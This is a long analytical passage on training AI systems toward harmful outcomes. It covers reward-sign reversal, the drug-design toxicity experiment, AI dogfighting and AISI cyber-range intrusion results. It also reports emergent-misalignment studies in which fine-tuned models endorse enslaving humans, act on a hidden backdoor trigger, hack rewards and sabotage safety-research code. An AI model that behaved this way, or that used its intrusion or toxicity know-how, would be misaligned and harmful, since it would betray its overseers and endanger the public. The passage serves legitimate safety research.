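The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) describes several definitions of evil that do not agree about most cases, as they should if evil were one definite thing. Hillel Steiner defines an evil act as a wrong act that its doer enjoys. Claudia Card defines evils as reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs. The table applies these two definitions and the two earlier ones to four invented cases, treating Bringsjord's definition of an evil person as if it were about acts.

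| Case | Bringsjord | Floridi and Sanders | Steiner | Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police stop a lone bomber just in time | Probably evil | Evil, since it could have done damage | Only if he enjoyed it | Not evil, since no harm followed |
| A program wipes a hospital's records by itself | Not evil | Evil | Not evil | Only if someone could foresee it and had no excuse |
| A contract killer takes no pleasure in the work | Not evil, since a client prompted it | Evil | Not evil | Evil |
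| Someone enjoys telling a wrong but trivial lie | Not evil | Not evil | Evil | Not evil |

No case gets the same verdict from all four. The disagreement is deepest over the hospital program, because philosophers who write about evil in the narrow sense of extreme wickedness accept that only a morally responsible agent can do evil, and Floridi and Sanders drop that requirement.

McGinn, in *A Theory of Evil*, describes the temptation to conclude that evil is too varied to define, since it includes genocide, slander, betrayal and perhaps the destruction of great works of art. The psychiatrist Robert Simon called trying to define evil "a fool's errand". Singer, in *The Concept of Evil*, replies that Simon never explained what a comprehensive definition would be, so his claim that nobody can produce one is vague. Singer's reply is reasonable, but the verdicts in the table still disagree.

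TechRadar's *Virtual evil available for all*, an opinion piece about E, takes the objection further. It argues that evil depends on context, isn't a quantity like weight or strength, and disappears once someone takes the trouble to understand the culprit's motives. Bill Skaggs made a similar point in a reader comment on Conscious Entities' *disobedience and ethical robots* (2014). His example was the killer robot in the first Terminator film, which is as evil as can be, while basically the same robot is good in the second film because it has different instructions. Skaggs concluded that nobody can build an objectively evil robot.

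Something that depends on context can still be specified. Whether a footballer is offside depends on where the other players are, but referees can rule on it because the rule includes that context. The Terminator example supports the second argument. The robot's capacity for violence stays the same from one film to the next while its instructions change, so that capacity could be specified without deciding whether the robot is evil. Understanding the motives behind a harmful act also doesn't remove the harm, since a customer whose bank account was emptied by a program has lost her money even if she understands perfectly why it happened.

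The claim that evil is not a quantity is harder to answer. The philosopher Luke Russell thinks an evil action is just a very wrongful one, which would give evil a scale. Todd Calder disagrees, partly because he thinks evil requires an intention to cause significant harm, while ordinary wrongdoing such as reckless behaviour does not. Even on Russell's view, nobody has a unit for comparing a broken leg with a betrayed friendship. The objection therefore works against the prediction of a machine "more evil than any human being", which probably has no definite meaning.

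### A proxy is enough

An engineer who wants a machine to do damage doesn't have to define harm, because training needs only a score, which can be a crude proxy such as money lost, files read or false beliefs produced.

Many such measures already exist because people want to prevent harm. A city's traffic planners may use a simulation that adds up the hours drivers lose in queues to look for road layouts that minimise the total. Someone who wanted to paralyse the city could use the same simulation to look for layouts that maximise it. Researchers reversed a drug-design program in this way, so that it selected for predicted toxicity instead of against it. Work on deception has protective uses too. Heidenreich's *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) reviews attempts to define lying in logic and presents them as a way to help software agents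 cope with others they can't trust.

The proxy usually measures a step towards harm rather than the harm itself. An intruder who reads a protected file gets full marks even if the file contains nothing sensitive. Turing's interrogator is not harmed by naming the wrong player, and a person who deceives a friend about a surprise party may be doing her a kindness. So engineers who try to specify a skill with a harmful result often specify a dual-use skill instead. The first premise of the second argument is most secure for dual-use skills.

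Scoring a harmful run is also much easier than certifying that a machine will never do harm. A trainer who wants damage can add up the damage from each attempt, but a safety inspector has to consider situations that nobody has tried. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every computational agent, whether it always behaves well. This result is closely related to the halting problem, and engineers can still prove things about particular programs.

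### Which harms are easiest to score

Wei's verifier's law, the claim that AI improves fastest where checking is easy, implies that some harms should be much easier to optimise than others. His five conditions apply to four harms roughly as follows.

| Condition | Breaking into a test computer | Shooting down a simulated aircraft | Fooling a stranger in a five-minute chat | Wearing down a town's trust in its council |
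|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on success | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Quick to check | Yes | Yes | Fairly | No, it takes years |
| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes | Only with many people | Only with many towns |
| Verdict tracks the real thing | Partly, since real networks differ | As well as the simulator does | Partly, since volunteers expect a trick | Poorly, since much else affects trust |
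| Graded results | Yes, by stages completed | Yes, by damage and time taken | Yes, by the person's confidence | Yes, by surveys |

The amount of practice available differs enormously from one capacity to another. If an attempt to break into a test computer takes one minute and a laboratory runs 1,000 such computers at once, the machine gets 1.44 million scored attempts a day. A hundred paid volunteers who each chat for eight hours, five minutes at a time, provide 9,600 conversations a day. Surveying 50 towns once a year would give researchers only 50 results a year, and a tax rise or a local scandal could spoil any of them.

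As a quicker proxy for trust, researchers could ask residents, right after they read a message, how much they trust the council. But a message that annoys people for ten minutes may have no effect a month later, so a machine trained on those answers might only learn to irritate. People also dispute what counts as damage. If the council is corrupt, a newspaper that exposes it lowers trust but helps the town. The objection from context applies fully here, because a survey can't distinguish deserved from undeserved distrust.

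The success of a fraud is easier to measure than the column on five-minute chats suggests, and criminals can measure it better than researchers can. A researcher needs volunteers, who know that somebody may be trying to fool them, whereas a criminal can count the payments that arrive. This count comes quickly, shows degrees of success and measures exactly what the criminal wants, although bad attempts cost money and may attract the police.

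Physical destruction is usually easy to recognise but expensive to practise. A machine that learned to sabotage turbines by trial and error would need many turbines. A simulator removes most of the cost, but the result then depends on how accurately it represents real turbines. If it is inaccurate, the machine might perfect a method that exploits a bug in the software and would not damage a real turbine.

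By this reasoning, engineers can most easily optimise harms that happen inside computers, or in simulations good enough to stand in for the world. Harms that depend on a person's immediate reaction are harder to optimise, and slow damage to trust, friendship or institutions is hardest. This ranking doesn't reflect how serious the harms are, since losing trust in every public institution might do a country more harm than a thousand break-ins.

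Harms at the bottom of the order may still be likely. A system trained to keep people watching videos could slowly damage their trust in each other even if no one scored the damage or wanted it. The delay that makes such a harm hard to target would also make it hard for the system's owners to notice.

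## What has happened when systems were optimised for harmful results

A traffic simulation can help someone lengthen a city's queues as easily as shorten them. People can reverse many other scores used to prevent harm in the same way, by putting a minus sign in front of them. Programmers have done this at least once by accident, and a drug company has done it on purpose.

### What a minus sign does

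Companies that train a language model on human ratings usually start with a model that already writes fluent text. They reward it for outputs that people rate highly, and they penalise it for drifting away from the original model. Without the penalty, training tends to end in odd, repetitive text that happens to score well. The standard objective is the average reward minus β times the distance from the original model:

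J(q) = Σ q(x)R(x) − β Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)).

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model produces the output x, q(x) is the probability after training, and R(x) is the reward for x. The second sum is the distance between the two models, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the models are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets how heavily this distance is penalised.

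The probabilities that make J as large as possible are

q*(x) = p(x)·exp(R(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(x)·exp(R(x)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one line. Substituting q* into the objective turns it into J(q) = β ln Z − β × (distance of q from q*). The first term is fixed and the distance can't be negative, so the best choice is q = q*.

Suppose a model can answer a customer's complaint in three ways.

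| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | After training, β = 0.5 | Reward reversed, β = 0.5 | Reward reversed, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 70% | 0 | 27.4% | 63.4% | 20.4% |
| Helpful | 25% | +1 | 72.3% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Insulting | 5% | −1 | 0.3% | 33.5% | 79.5% |

When β is 0.5, reversing the reward multiplies the insulting reply's weight by e², or about 7.4, from 0.05 to 0.37. The bland reply's weight stays at 0.70, and the helpful reply's falls to 0.03. Dividing by the total of 1.10 gives the insult a probability of about 33%. If β is 0.25, the multiplier is e⁴, or about 55, and the insult's probability rises to about 80%.

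The people who reverse the reward don't need to know anything about insults. They reuse the original model, the training method, and the ratings that other people supplied to prevent insults.

The formula also limits what a reversal can do. No reward can raise the probability of an output that the original model never produces, because that probability starts at zero. If the insulting reply had started at one in a billion, reversing its reward at β = 0.5 would have raised it to only about ten in a billion. Someone who wants a harmful result that the original model almost never produces needs a much smaller β, much larger rewards, or a different starting model.

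### OpenAI's sign error

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an accidental reversal while training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue text in a positive tone. Paid raters looked at four samples at a time and picked the best. While tidying the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the training began to favour negative text. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to anything sexually explicit, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when the training had finished.

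According to OpenAI, reversing the reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the distance penalty, and the text stayed fluent. This is puzzling at first, because reversing the penalty in the formula above would reward the model for moving away from the original.

If both terms change sign, the best strategy is always to give the reply with the highest value of −R(x) − β ln p(x). If the table also had a fourth reply, a string of random characters with a starting probability of one in a trillion and a reward of 0, that string would score 13.8 at β = 0.5 and the insult would score 2.5, so the model would produce gibberish.

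The bug probably reversed the combined score, including the penalty, and then reversed the penalty again. The penalty would then have worked normally while the reward was reversed, as in the last two columns of the table. This is an inference, because OpenAI's post describes the bug only in words, but it is consistent with the fluent text the model produced.

The post calls the output "maximally bad", which is true only on the raters' scale. A language model can write more harmful things than explicit text. The system produced explicit text because the raters had been instructed to give it the lowest scores, and a reversed search finds the worst score, whatever the score measures.

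Another experiment in the same post suggests that getting the worst score can be very different from producing the worst result. OpenAI asked raters to penalise inaccurate summaries, but raters in a hurry came to favour any summary that copied sentences from the original article. After training, only 2.5% of the sentences in the model's summaries of news articles were new, compared with 91.7% before. Reversing that reward would have pushed the model towards rewording everything. Many of the reworded summaries would have been false, since only 6 of the 30 that OpenAI checked from the untrained model were accurate. But learning to avoid copying would not have taught the model to lie skilfully.

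The raters did their job properly throughout the faulty run, but their low marks for explicit text led the program to produce more of it. Raters who can only give marks have no way to report that the marks are having the wrong effect. OpenAI suggests that a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line, would have let a rater halt the training.

Nobody at OpenAI wanted this result, and GPT-2 did not exceed people at anything, so the accident supports only part of the second argument. A measure intended to prevent a harm can direct training towards it, but the resulting machine's skill depends on the model and the amount of training, and reversing the measure's sign changes neither.

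### A drug-design program that searched for poisons

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, holds a conference every two years on how new science might affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. For the 2021 meeting, it invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, to talk about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI.

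The company had a program that proposed new molecules. It normally rewarded a molecule for its predicted medical effect and penalised it for predicted toxicity. To prepare the talk, the staff made the program reward toxicity as well. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that scored within the range they had set. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical warfare agents, and new molecules that the program predicted to be even more toxic.

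King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) confirms that nobody made any of the molecules. Fabio Urbina of the company and three co-authors published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 and withheld the details of the method. Ekins, the company's chief executive, reproduces the article's first page in the slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. On that page, the four admit that they had never thought about misuse, even when they worked on earlier projects involving Ebola and neurotoxins.

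The headline number is easy to misread because the program only predicted toxicity. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* quotes the authors' description of a "generator of likely deadly molecules" and responds, "Well, maybe." In *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, Stańczak and Niazi (2026) rightly argue that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such a program and how many candidates it then finds, but not that any particular candidate is toxic.

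A toxicity predictor can be good at helping people avoid poisons and still be poor at finding them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a million candidate molecules include 100 extremely toxic ones. The predictor catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 10,000. This would suit a drug company well, since it removes 90% of the worst poisons and loses only 1% of the other candidates. But only about one in 112 of the flagged molecules is extremely toxic, and nobody can tell which without making and testing them. That is still far better than choosing at random, which would find one in 10,000. By Goodhart's law, the molecules with the highest predicted toxicity are also among those most likely to have exaggerated scores.

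VX and other known agents appeared on the list even though, according to the team, they were not in the data used to train the program. This is some evidence that the search could find compounds that are actually toxic. But the team had directed the search towards agents of this kind, so finding them was less surprising.

The exercise also did not compare the quality of the program's candidates with that of a list drawn up by chemists. The program produced almost two candidates a second, which no chemist could match, but the exercise does not show whether it is better than people at designing poisons or only at listing possible ones.

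### Whether the candidates added to the danger

In *A different shade of grey*, a response published a month after the article, von Csefalvay (2022) agrees that the reversal was easy. He thinks almost anyone who has worked on computational drug design knows that a program built to lower toxicity can also raise it. He calls the article "trivial genius". But he thinks an AI-designed chemical weapon is very unlikely ever to pose more than a theoretical threat.

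One of his reasons is that a molecule designed on a computer may be impractical to make or may not work as predicted. The models can't reliably assess whether anyone could make a molecule at a reasonable cost, and many promising drugs have failed because no one could. Others work in the laboratory but do nothing in patients, or have effects that no one predicted. Predicted poisons would presumably fail about as often.

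He adds that weapons designers care about more than toxicity, so they might prefer a less toxic substance with better physical properties. In the terms of the second argument, the company specified toxicity, which is a crude proxy for usefulness as a weapon.

His best argument is that nobody needs a new nerve agent. The known ones are lethal enough, and existing antidotes would work equally well on new ones that act in the same way. If so, the other 39,999 molecules add little to the danger from the first, which is decades old.

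Von Csefalvay concludes that regulation would hamper research without making anyone safer, because it would stop only weak actors, while a determined state would ignore it. This conclusion is less persuasive, because stopping weak actors is useful when the concern includes lone attackers and small groups, who far outnumber hostile states. His technical reasons also depend on the tools of 2022, especially on how little they helped with the steps between designing a substance and making it.

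The paper had recommended measures including controlled online access to such models, a hotline for reporting people who work on toxic molecules without a medical purpose, and more ethical training for science and computing students, according to King's College London. Evans (2022), in *When All Research Is Dual Use*, replies that good intentions and better training aren't enough. He sees science as a social system in which institutional culture, money and politics help determine whether anyone asks how a tool could do harm. The company's experience supports him, because its staff were well-meaning experts who first asked that question when a conference organiser raised it.

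Ekins writes in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that the result alarmed the authors too, and that the company had not licensed the program to anyone. His slides describe a messy publication process. The authors removed details themselves, and Spiez Laboratory approved the article before they submitted it. The journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. After five months the article came out by accident, before anyone had told the authors. The White House and several arms-control bodies then sent invitations, and the FBI telephoned.

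The slides end less confidently than the 2022 article. Ekins says publication got more people to engage with dual use, but he asks whether the article should have been published at all. He now recommends weighing benefits against risks before starting such a project, and asking "Should the work even be done?" His doubt is reasonable. If every specialist already knew that the score could be reversed, as von Csefalvay believes, then specialists learned little from the article, and those who learned most were outsiders, both officials who could act on the warning and people who might be tempted by the idea.

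More recent assessments still disagree about how much AI adds to the danger. In the opinion piece *The Sarin shortcut*, Jogalekar (2025) argues that AI tools make the misuse of nerve agents "marginally but consequentially more probable". Jogalekar considers the increase small but important because the harm would be so large.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the treaty against them, convened 15 experts to examine AI. In their report (OPCW, 2026), they cite the drug-design exercise to illustrate the dual-use concern and conclude that such models can, in some set-ups, reduce the expertise people need to explore dangerous substances.

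The report also addresses the gap between designing a chemical weapon and making one. In the past, making one required hands-on experience, materials, specialised equipment and suppliers. According to the group, AI tools now help with some of the planning, and automated laboratories may reduce the need for practical skill, although such laboratories are still found mostly in advanced research settings. Von Csefalvay's objection has therefore probably weakened somewhat since 2022. The OPCW group doesn't estimate how much easier the task has become, and it recommends monitoring and contact with software suppliers rather than declaring an emergency.

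Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, think such scenarios already get too much attention. They complain that hypothetical AI-enabled weapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses a chemical agent in Ukraine and the Chinese military rethinks biological warfare. A government could accept their view of priorities, put most of its effort into countering existing weapons, and still require the makers of molecule-design software to know who their customers are.

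### Training a model in one bad practice

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that a model can become broadly harmful without anyone reversing a score. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

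On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humanity, and others contained dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is a better guide to the model's general behaviour. The researchers used another language model to grade the answers and exclude incoherent ones.

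Insecure code could have this effect for several reasons, so the researchers trained other versions for comparison.

| Training examples | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the hole unmentioned | Misaligned about 20% of the time |
| Secure code | Almost never misaligned |
| Insecure code that the user requested for a security class | Almost never misaligned |
| Mostly ordinary conversations, with a few in which the assistant grants harmful requests | Seldom misaligned, but far readier to grant harmful requests |

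The security-class version is the most informative of these. It learned from the same insecure code, so it had the same practice at writing security holes, but the reason for writing them was different. The first version apparently learned something from its training about what sort of assistant would give people such code, and this carried over to other subjects. The last row shows that the first version had not merely lost its habit of refusing bad requests.

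Betley and colleagues also trained a version of the model to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the user's message. On the selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about half the time when the marker was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent, so a tester who didn't know about the marker would probably have missed the problem.

Other groups have obtained similar results, so the effect isn't limited to code or to GPT-4o. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, and nearly all were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

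*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters became stronger in the affected models, and that further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

A model can also pick up a bad practice by itself. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks of the kind the company uses in training. The model then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotaging code for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. As in the security-class experiment, changing the apparent reason for an act changed what else the model learned from it.

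These experiments complicate the second argument, which assumes that someone can train a machine in one harmful skill and get only that skill. Turner, Soligo and two colleagues tried to do this in a follow-up, *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* (2025), by training a model to give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data did not work. They succeeded by penalising changes in the model's answers on other subjects, measured with the same kind of distance as in the standard objective. The resulting model still fitted its training examples less well, for a given amount of change to its parameters, than one trained without the penalty.

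Training a narrow harmful skill is therefore possible but takes extra care. Without that care, a criminal who trains a model to cheat customers may get one that also gives the criminal bad advice, or that makes a customer suspicious by praising tyranny. These failures would protect other people a little. A security company can more easily train a model to find weaknesses, because it can honestly present the work as defence.

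The results concern propensity much more than capacity. GPT-4o could already write insecure code before it was trained to, and the training did not make it more capable of enslaving people. Even on the selected questions, about 80% of the trained model's answers were unobjectionable.

### Keeping designs away from the worst reversal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of very powerful AI since the early 2000s, proposed a rule to guard against reversals far worse than OpenAI's. Designers of a generally capable AI should keep its design far from any design that would bring about a future worse than the quick death of everyone, such as one in which a machine keeps people alive to torment them. He calls such a possible future a hyperexistential risk.

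"Far" refers to the number and size of the changes needed to turn one design into the other. Suppose a machine contains a complete and accurate description of what people value, V, and acts to make V as large as possible. A machine that makes V as small as possible differs from it by one minus sign. A programming error, or even a cosmic ray flipping a single bit, could make that change. An extortionist could also use the description to find the most effective threat.

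Yudkowsky accepts that any machine powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that could destroy it, just as a calculator that outputs 34 is close to one that outputs −34. The only defence against that kind of catastrophe is to prevent the errors that would cause it. But most faulty goals would lead a powerful machine to kill people rather than torment them, because torment requires a goal that specifies it. Since so few goals do, he thinks designers can stay well away from them.

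One apparent remedy is to give the machine a decoy by defining the worst possible event as something harmless, such as the existence of a sheet of paper with a certain meaningless string of characters on it. If the sign of its objective flips, the machine fills the universe with these sheets instead of making people suffer. Yudkowsky rejects this version because a machine able to redesign itself might notice that such a sheet would hardly ever appear except through the decoy. The easiest way to prevent such a sheet from appearing would then be to delete the decoy from its successor.

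His preferred remedy for early systems is to leave out any description of fates worse than death. The machine would do limited tasks and avoid side effects that its operators had not approved. If people label examples for it, they can give death and anything worse the same label, "bad".

The formula for the reversed reward shows why this might help. Suppose that under the original model a quick death for everyone is 400 times as probable as a much worse fate. Suppose also that their rewards are −1 and −2 respectively, and that β is 0.1. Reversing the reward favours the worse fate by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which makes it about 55 times as probable as quick death. If both have a reward of −1, the machine is still disastrous, but the reversal leaves their ratio at 400 to one because the reward no longer distinguishes between them.

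OpenAI's raters did the opposite. They put explicit text at the very bottom of the scale, and the reversed training went straight to it.

A common objection to the rule is that people would notice a reversed machine in time. The objection is strong for a system that learns from scratch on a reversed score, because it does badly long before it has learned enough to hide anything, and its makers can switch it off. It is weaker for language models, which acquire most of their knowledge before anyone trains them on ratings. OpenAI's researchers noticed their error only after the run had finished. A future system that could already deceive its makers when the reversed training began would be harder to catch.

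Another objection is that a perfect reversal requires a nearly perfect description of human values, which no one knows how to write. Reversing a crude description would probably produce something useless or at most lethal, much as GPT-2 produced obscene text rather than the worst text imaginable. On this view, the machines people can build today are far from the danger, and the rule will matter only if people get much better at describing what they care about. Many alignment researchers are trying to do that, so the rule might conflict with their work just when it began to matter.

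A reversed sign can also be treated as an ordinary bug, of a kind programmers already know about. An extra hour checking the code, or a short trial run with somebody awake to read the output, would probably have caught OpenAI's. These precautions take little time and are worth taking whether or not the larger worry is sound. But they don't address extortion, and they depend on the people in charge being careful every time.

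A drawback of the rule is that a machine that gives every terrible outcome the same label has no basis for choosing the lesser evil when it can't avoid both. A hospital would not want a triage system that scored a painless death and a slow, agonising one the same. It is also unclear whether designers can still leave the information out. Language models learn from human writing, including histories of torture and accounts by its victims, so they contain detailed descriptions of what people dread most, whatever labels their trainers use.

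## Combat, computer intrusion and persuasion as measured skills

The drug-design exercise included no comparison with human chemists. The evidence is better for air combat, computer intrusion and persuasion, where researchers have compared machines with skilled people, or at least with an estimate of how long skilled people would need to do the same task.

### Air combat

In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the United States military, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had written programs to fly a simulated F-16 fighter against another at close range, using only the gun. An aircraft lost health while it was within range and inside a narrow cone ahead of its opponent's nose, and lost it faster at shorter distances. The simulator could therefore score every fight automatically, with partial credit for damage.

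The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset. DARPA identified him only by his call sign, Banger. The program won all five fights, and he never hit it. If the two had been equally good, the program would have had about a 3% chance of winning all five. This is fair evidence that it was better than Banger under those rules, but he was the only human it was compared with.

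Engineers trained the program for this one skill. It learned by trial and error for what the company says was the equivalent of about 12 years of flying, and its score depended on shooting the other aircraft without getting shot. Air combat most clearly illustrates the second argument, because its purpose is to destroy an enemy and the engineers optimised the skill openly, on a military contract.

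The contest left out much of real air combat. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position and speed, which a pilot has to judge. The program also favoured head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision, whereas a collision in the simulator would only lose the program a game. Real fighters carry missiles and often fire them before the pilots can see each other.

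DARPA and the Air Force then moved to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. Machine-learning programs first flew it in December 2022. Over 21 flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of its software, and in September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. According to DARPA, the safety pilots on board never had to switch the program off during the dogfights. DARPA didn't reveal who won, so the flights show that such a program can handle a real fighter within safety limits, but not how it compares with a human pilot.

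Neither machine was an autonomous weapon, which the US Defense Department defines as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The US Navy has had a limited version since 1980, the Phalanx gun, which can fire automatically at missiles approaching a ship because a sailor would be too slow. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target, because jamming often cuts the radio link. If a person picked the target, these drones are only semi-autonomous under the US definition.

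Armed forces want more autonomy in weapons because autonomous weapons can keep working when communications are jammed, react quickly, keep crews out of danger and let one operator direct many machines. The law of armed conflict doesn't forbid autonomy as such. It permits attacks on enemy fighters, requires attackers to distinguish them from civilians, and forbids attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage. American policy, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each shot. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could eventually obey the law better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger and don't need to shoot first to protect themselves.

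Arkin's case depends on the part of the task that is hardest to score. A simulator can score a destroyed aircraft at once, but whether a man near a checkpoint is a fighter, a farmer or somebody trying to surrender depends on context, and people who watch the recording afterwards may disagree. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander and pointless to punish the machine. Other critics fear that two automated forces could escalate a clash before their governments could stop them. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026. The talks in Geneva, which began in 2014 and need consensus, had not produced one by the start of 2026.

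Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. On average, the experts gave "weapons and cyberattacks" a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. Either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses would count as a catastrophe. The figure therefore covers a very expensive cyberattack as well as a war, and is of little use for estimating the risk from autonomous weapons in particular.

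### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI counts how many a model completes. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. This is a weaker baseline than Banger, because it is an estimate and doesn't include a success rate. AISI has a firmer baseline for a separate set of shorter security tasks. It timed experts on over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest.

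AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete attack, in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

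By the summer, more models could complete the attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, reports that four publicly released closed models had done so, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded in 1 of 10. It is open-weight, meaning that Moonshot AI publishes its parameters and anyone with enough computers can run it.

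Completion rates like these can rise quickly because the attack has 32 steps. Suppose every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attempt. A model that passes each step with probability p then completes the attack with probability p³².

| Model | Complete attacks | Implied success rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 in 10 | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.5, and Mythos Preview in April | 3 in 10 | 96.3% |
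| Mythos Preview in May | 6 in 10 | 98.4% |

On this simple model, Mythos Preview doubled its completion rate by cutting its failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6%. But real steps differ in difficulty. The formula predicts that the April version would average about 18 steps, so its average of 22 suggests that it mostly got stuck on later steps. With only ten attempts, six successes are also compatible with a true rate anywhere between 26% and 88%.

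On 1 December 2026 AISI published results for a harder network, which its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as having stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had spent five months building the network, and said it "was solved the first time we used it", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

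Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These figures don't compare the models with people, but $168 would pay for less than two hours of work by a human expert who charged $100 an hour.

Results are more mixed in tests on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges rated easy, the success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra. It rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any at the top level. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the ratings are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

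Both Astra models are general-purpose language models, and none of these models is a specialised intrusion program. Much of what they need for an attack is also useful for ordinary programming. Working out why a piece of software crashes, for example, is part of finding out how someone could misuse it. The similar growth measured in security and software tasks fits this explanation. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown roughly sixfold a year. From METR's results it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, or roughly sevenfold growth a year.

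Similar trends are weak evidence that one skill causes the other, because greater computing power could improve both. Companies may also train their models directly on security exercises, which a program can score quickly and cheaply, and they publish little about what they train their models on. A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same ordinary programming tasks and add security exercises for only one of them. If the copy without the exercises did nearly as well on AISI's networks, intrusion skill would be mostly a by-product of programming skill. General programming skill probably explains a large part of the results, but nobody outside the companies can say how large until someone publishes such a comparison.

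The tests also left out much of what protects a real company. The Last Ones had no defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection, but nobody was watching the network, which was small and had no real users or cloud services. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up error gave the models more access than AISI intended, though they still had no login details.

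AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or a human guide might improve it. That reasonably describes the models' skill on this network, but not their chances against a company whose staff respond. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without help.

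### Persuading strangers

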